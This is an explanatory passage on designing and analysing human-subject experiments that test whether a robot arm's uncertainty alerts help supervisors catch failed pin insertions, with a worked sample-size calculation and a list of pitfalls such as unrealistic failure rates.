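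In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a partly hidden map. Participants could steer the robot or let it drive itself, and could switch at any time. Craters ended the task, and patches of debris sent the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants earned more for succeeding and for letting the robot drive.

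The robot's policy came from planning with a known model of the map, not from demonstrations. Before a task, software simulated 100 attempts and turned the results into a statement of the robot's confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". One group received these statements and another received randomly chosen ones. Everyone also did some tasks without a statement. In a separate comparison, some participants had a robot that followed its plan and others had one that often acted at random.

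People failed significantly less often with informed statements than with none. They also abandoned more tasks, probably because they learned from the statement that a task was hard, so part of the reduction in failures came from not attempting it. Trust did not rise significantly. People steered more when the statement expressed low confidence and let the robot drive when it expressed high confidence.

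However, people tended to follow the statements whether or not they were accurate, so a change in behaviour after a cue does not prove that the cue carries useful information. Conlon and colleagues left the random statements out of their statistical test of task outcomes, so that test does not show how much accuracy contributed to the improvement.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes experiments with a simulated delivery robot in which supervisors who received two kinds of confidence report completed more deliveries than those in other groups. A confidence report made before a task can become outdated as conditions change. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* has the robot reassess its chances of success when something unexpected happens, but the only test with a supervisor was a demonstration.

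### A test protocol

A builder can fill this gap at the bench with an experiment in which each participant works under four conditions:

- **No cue.** The supervisor can take over at any time.
- **Real cue.** The alert sounds when the policy's score passes the threshold.
- **Random cue.** The same alert sounds equally often, but at random moments while the arm is working.
- **Automatic handover.** When the score passes the same threshold, the arm stops and the supervisor has to steer.

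The software can give each random-cue session the same number of alerts as another participant's real-cue session. Participants should know that alerts vary in quality, but not which session has random ones. If the real cue is no better than the random one, any improvement over working without a cue comes from being reminded to look. Comparing the real cue with automatic handover shows whether letting the supervisor decide helps.

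#### The second task

Participants should have a second task that competes for their attention, such as measuring finished housings, and their pay should depend on both tasks. In the study by Dass and colleagues, the screen showed either the robot's camera view or the second task, and people pressed a button to switch between them. The same setup at the bench would record when a supervisor was looking at the robot, but it would keep them from noticing a tilt out of the corner of their eye.

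The builder also needs to know how well people do the second task when there is no robot to supervise. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using *dual-task cost*, the percentage increase in completion time when a second task is added. If measuring a housing takes 10 seconds alone and 12 seconds while supervising, the dual-task cost is 20 per cent.

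#### Failures planted in advance

At the bench, only one pin in 200 jams, which is too rare for a short experiment, so the builder could plant 12 failures in a 40-minute session of 80 insertions. Eight could use tilted or unfamiliar pins that raise the policy's score. The other four should be confident failures, in which all the networks agree on a movement that will jam the pin. A slightly displaced housing might cause this, but the builder must check in advance that the score stays low.

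The confident failures show whether supervisors keep watching when no cue appears. An uncertainty score can miss dangers, as it did in the driving example from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. Most of these failures should come late in the session, after participants have had time to start relying on the alerts. The set-ups should be equally difficult in all four conditions but appear in a different order in each, so that participants can't memorise them.

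Before the experiment, the builder should run every set-up several times without human help. Failures from which the robot sometimes recovers on its own are unsuitable, because a takeover may have been unnecessary.

#### Running the sessions

Each participant first practises with the hand controller and watches the robot succeed and fail. The study in *MILE* similarly began by showing people three runs of the policy so that they knew what it could do. Each condition should come first, second, third and last equally often across participants. Spreading the four sessions over two days limits tiredness.

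#### What to measure

- **Failures averted:** the share of planted failures in which the supervisor saves the pin, with the confident failures also counted separately.
- **Needless takeovers:** the share of good insertions in which the supervisor takes control.
- **Reaction time:** the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the supervisor's first movement of the controller. Starting the clock at the alert would make a comparison with the no-cue sessions impossible.
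- **Workload and second-task score:** a NASA-TLX rating after each session, together with the speed and accuracy of the measurements.
- **Later policy quality:** the success rate of policies trained on the corrections from each condition, tested without help on new insertions.

Counting interventions is not enough to test a cue. *Easy-IIL* (2026) uses the intervention rate to measure the burden on the human, but a supervisor who prevents ten failed pin insertions can have the same rate as one who interrupts ten good ones.

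Measuring policy quality requires two comparisons. Training on all the corrections from each condition shows the practical result. Training on an equal number of human actions from each condition shows whether the corrections were better or just more numerous, a question that the ThriftyDAgger results leave open. Everyone should supervise the same policy during the sessions, because retraining between sessions would mix the effect of the cue with the effect of a changing robot. The user study in *BlenDAgger* (2026) avoided this problem by using policies trained in advance on expert data, so it could not measure how participants' corrections would have improved the robot.

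#### How many people

When each person works under every condition, the analysis compares people with themselves. The required number of participants is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / d² + z₁² / 2

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between one person's results in two conditions. z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false finding, and z₂ on the accepted risk of missing a real difference. Comparing the real cue with each of the other three conditions takes three tests, and dividing the usual 5 per cent risk of a false finding among them gives z₁ = 2.39. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference gives z₂ = 0.84.

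Each person's result varies partly by luck, because a session contains only m planted failures. If supervisors avert a share p of them, then

σ² = 2p(1 − p) / m + τ²

where τ describes how much the benefit of the cue differs between people. Suppose p is 0.65, τ is 0.10, and the builder wants to detect an improvement of 15 percentage points. With 12 failures in each session, σ² = 0.455/12 + 0.01 = 0.048, and n is about 25. Rounding up to a multiple of four, so that the orders stay balanced, gives 28 people.

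| Planted failures per session | People needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 64 |
| 12 | 28 |
| 24 | 20 |

The first row applies to the four confident failures if the builder analyses them separately. With 28 people, the builder can therefore show that a cue helps overall but can easily miss a decline in supervisors' own monitoring. These numbers depend on guesses about p and τ, which a pilot with six or eight people can improve.

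### How such a test can mislead

A high rate of planted failures makes the cue seem more reliable than it will be in normal work. Suppose it catches 70 per cent of failing insertions and sounds in 2 per cent of good ones. In a session with 12 failures in 80 insertions, 86 per cent of its alerts would be correct, compared with 15 per cent at the normal failure rate. Participants would learn to trust the alert, but colleagues using it in normal work might soon ignore it. Adding false alarms to the session can't fully solve this, because bringing the figure down to 15 per cent would require about 48 of them among only 68 good insertions. After the experiment, the builder should test the cue over several ordinary shifts, in which failures are as rare as usual.

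A cue that reduces losses in a test session can also increase them in ordinary use, where failures are rarer. Suppose the cue raises the share of failures averted from 55 to 75 per cent but increases needless takeovers from 2 to 5 per cent of good insertions. If a jam counts as a loss of 20 units and a needless takeover as a loss of 2, the cue reduces losses by about 44 units in the test session. Over 1,000 ordinary insertions, it averts one extra jam but causes about 30 extra takeovers, for a net loss of 40 units. The builder should therefore recalculate the results at the normal failure rate, and add the value of any extra work the supervisor can do, before deciding whether to use the cue.

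The sessions in the walking-robot study lasted ten minutes and those with the tennis balls two, which is too short to show the full vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time. Even 40 minutes may be too short for complacency to develop. Participants also know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to go wrong.

Habits can carry over from one condition to another. Someone who has just worked with random alerts may ignore the real ones in the next session, and someone used to good alerts may watch less when there are none. Varying the order spreads this effect across the conditions but doesn't remove it. The builder can check for it by comparing only each participant's first session, although each condition then has a quarter of the participants.

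Several other problems come from how researchers choose cases, settings and measures:

- A builder who selects failures that the score detects well will overestimate the cue. Someone who has not seen the scores should choose most of the failures from past incidents.
- A poorly adjusted alternative makes a new method look better. In the user study for *REALM*, the researchers had difficulty finding a setting for the comparison method that recognised one kind of decision point without also producing false requests. Each method should get the same amount of tuning, on runs that are not part of the test.
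- Average reaction time covers only the failures that people noticed. A cue that helps them catch difficult cases late can make the average worse, so the builder should report missed failures alongside it.
- An analysis can exaggerate the certainty of a result by treating many insertions by one person as if they came from many people, as the tunnel study seems to have done with its runs.
- A person who judges from video whether a takeover was needed may favour the cue. The video should therefore contain no alert sounds or lights.

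The result applies only to the tested version of the policy and its score. Retraining may remove failures that the cue used to catch, or create new ones with low uncertainty that it misses. After each retraining, the builder can replay the planted set-ups without a supervisor and check which still trigger an alert. If the alerts have changed substantially, the cue needs a new test with people.
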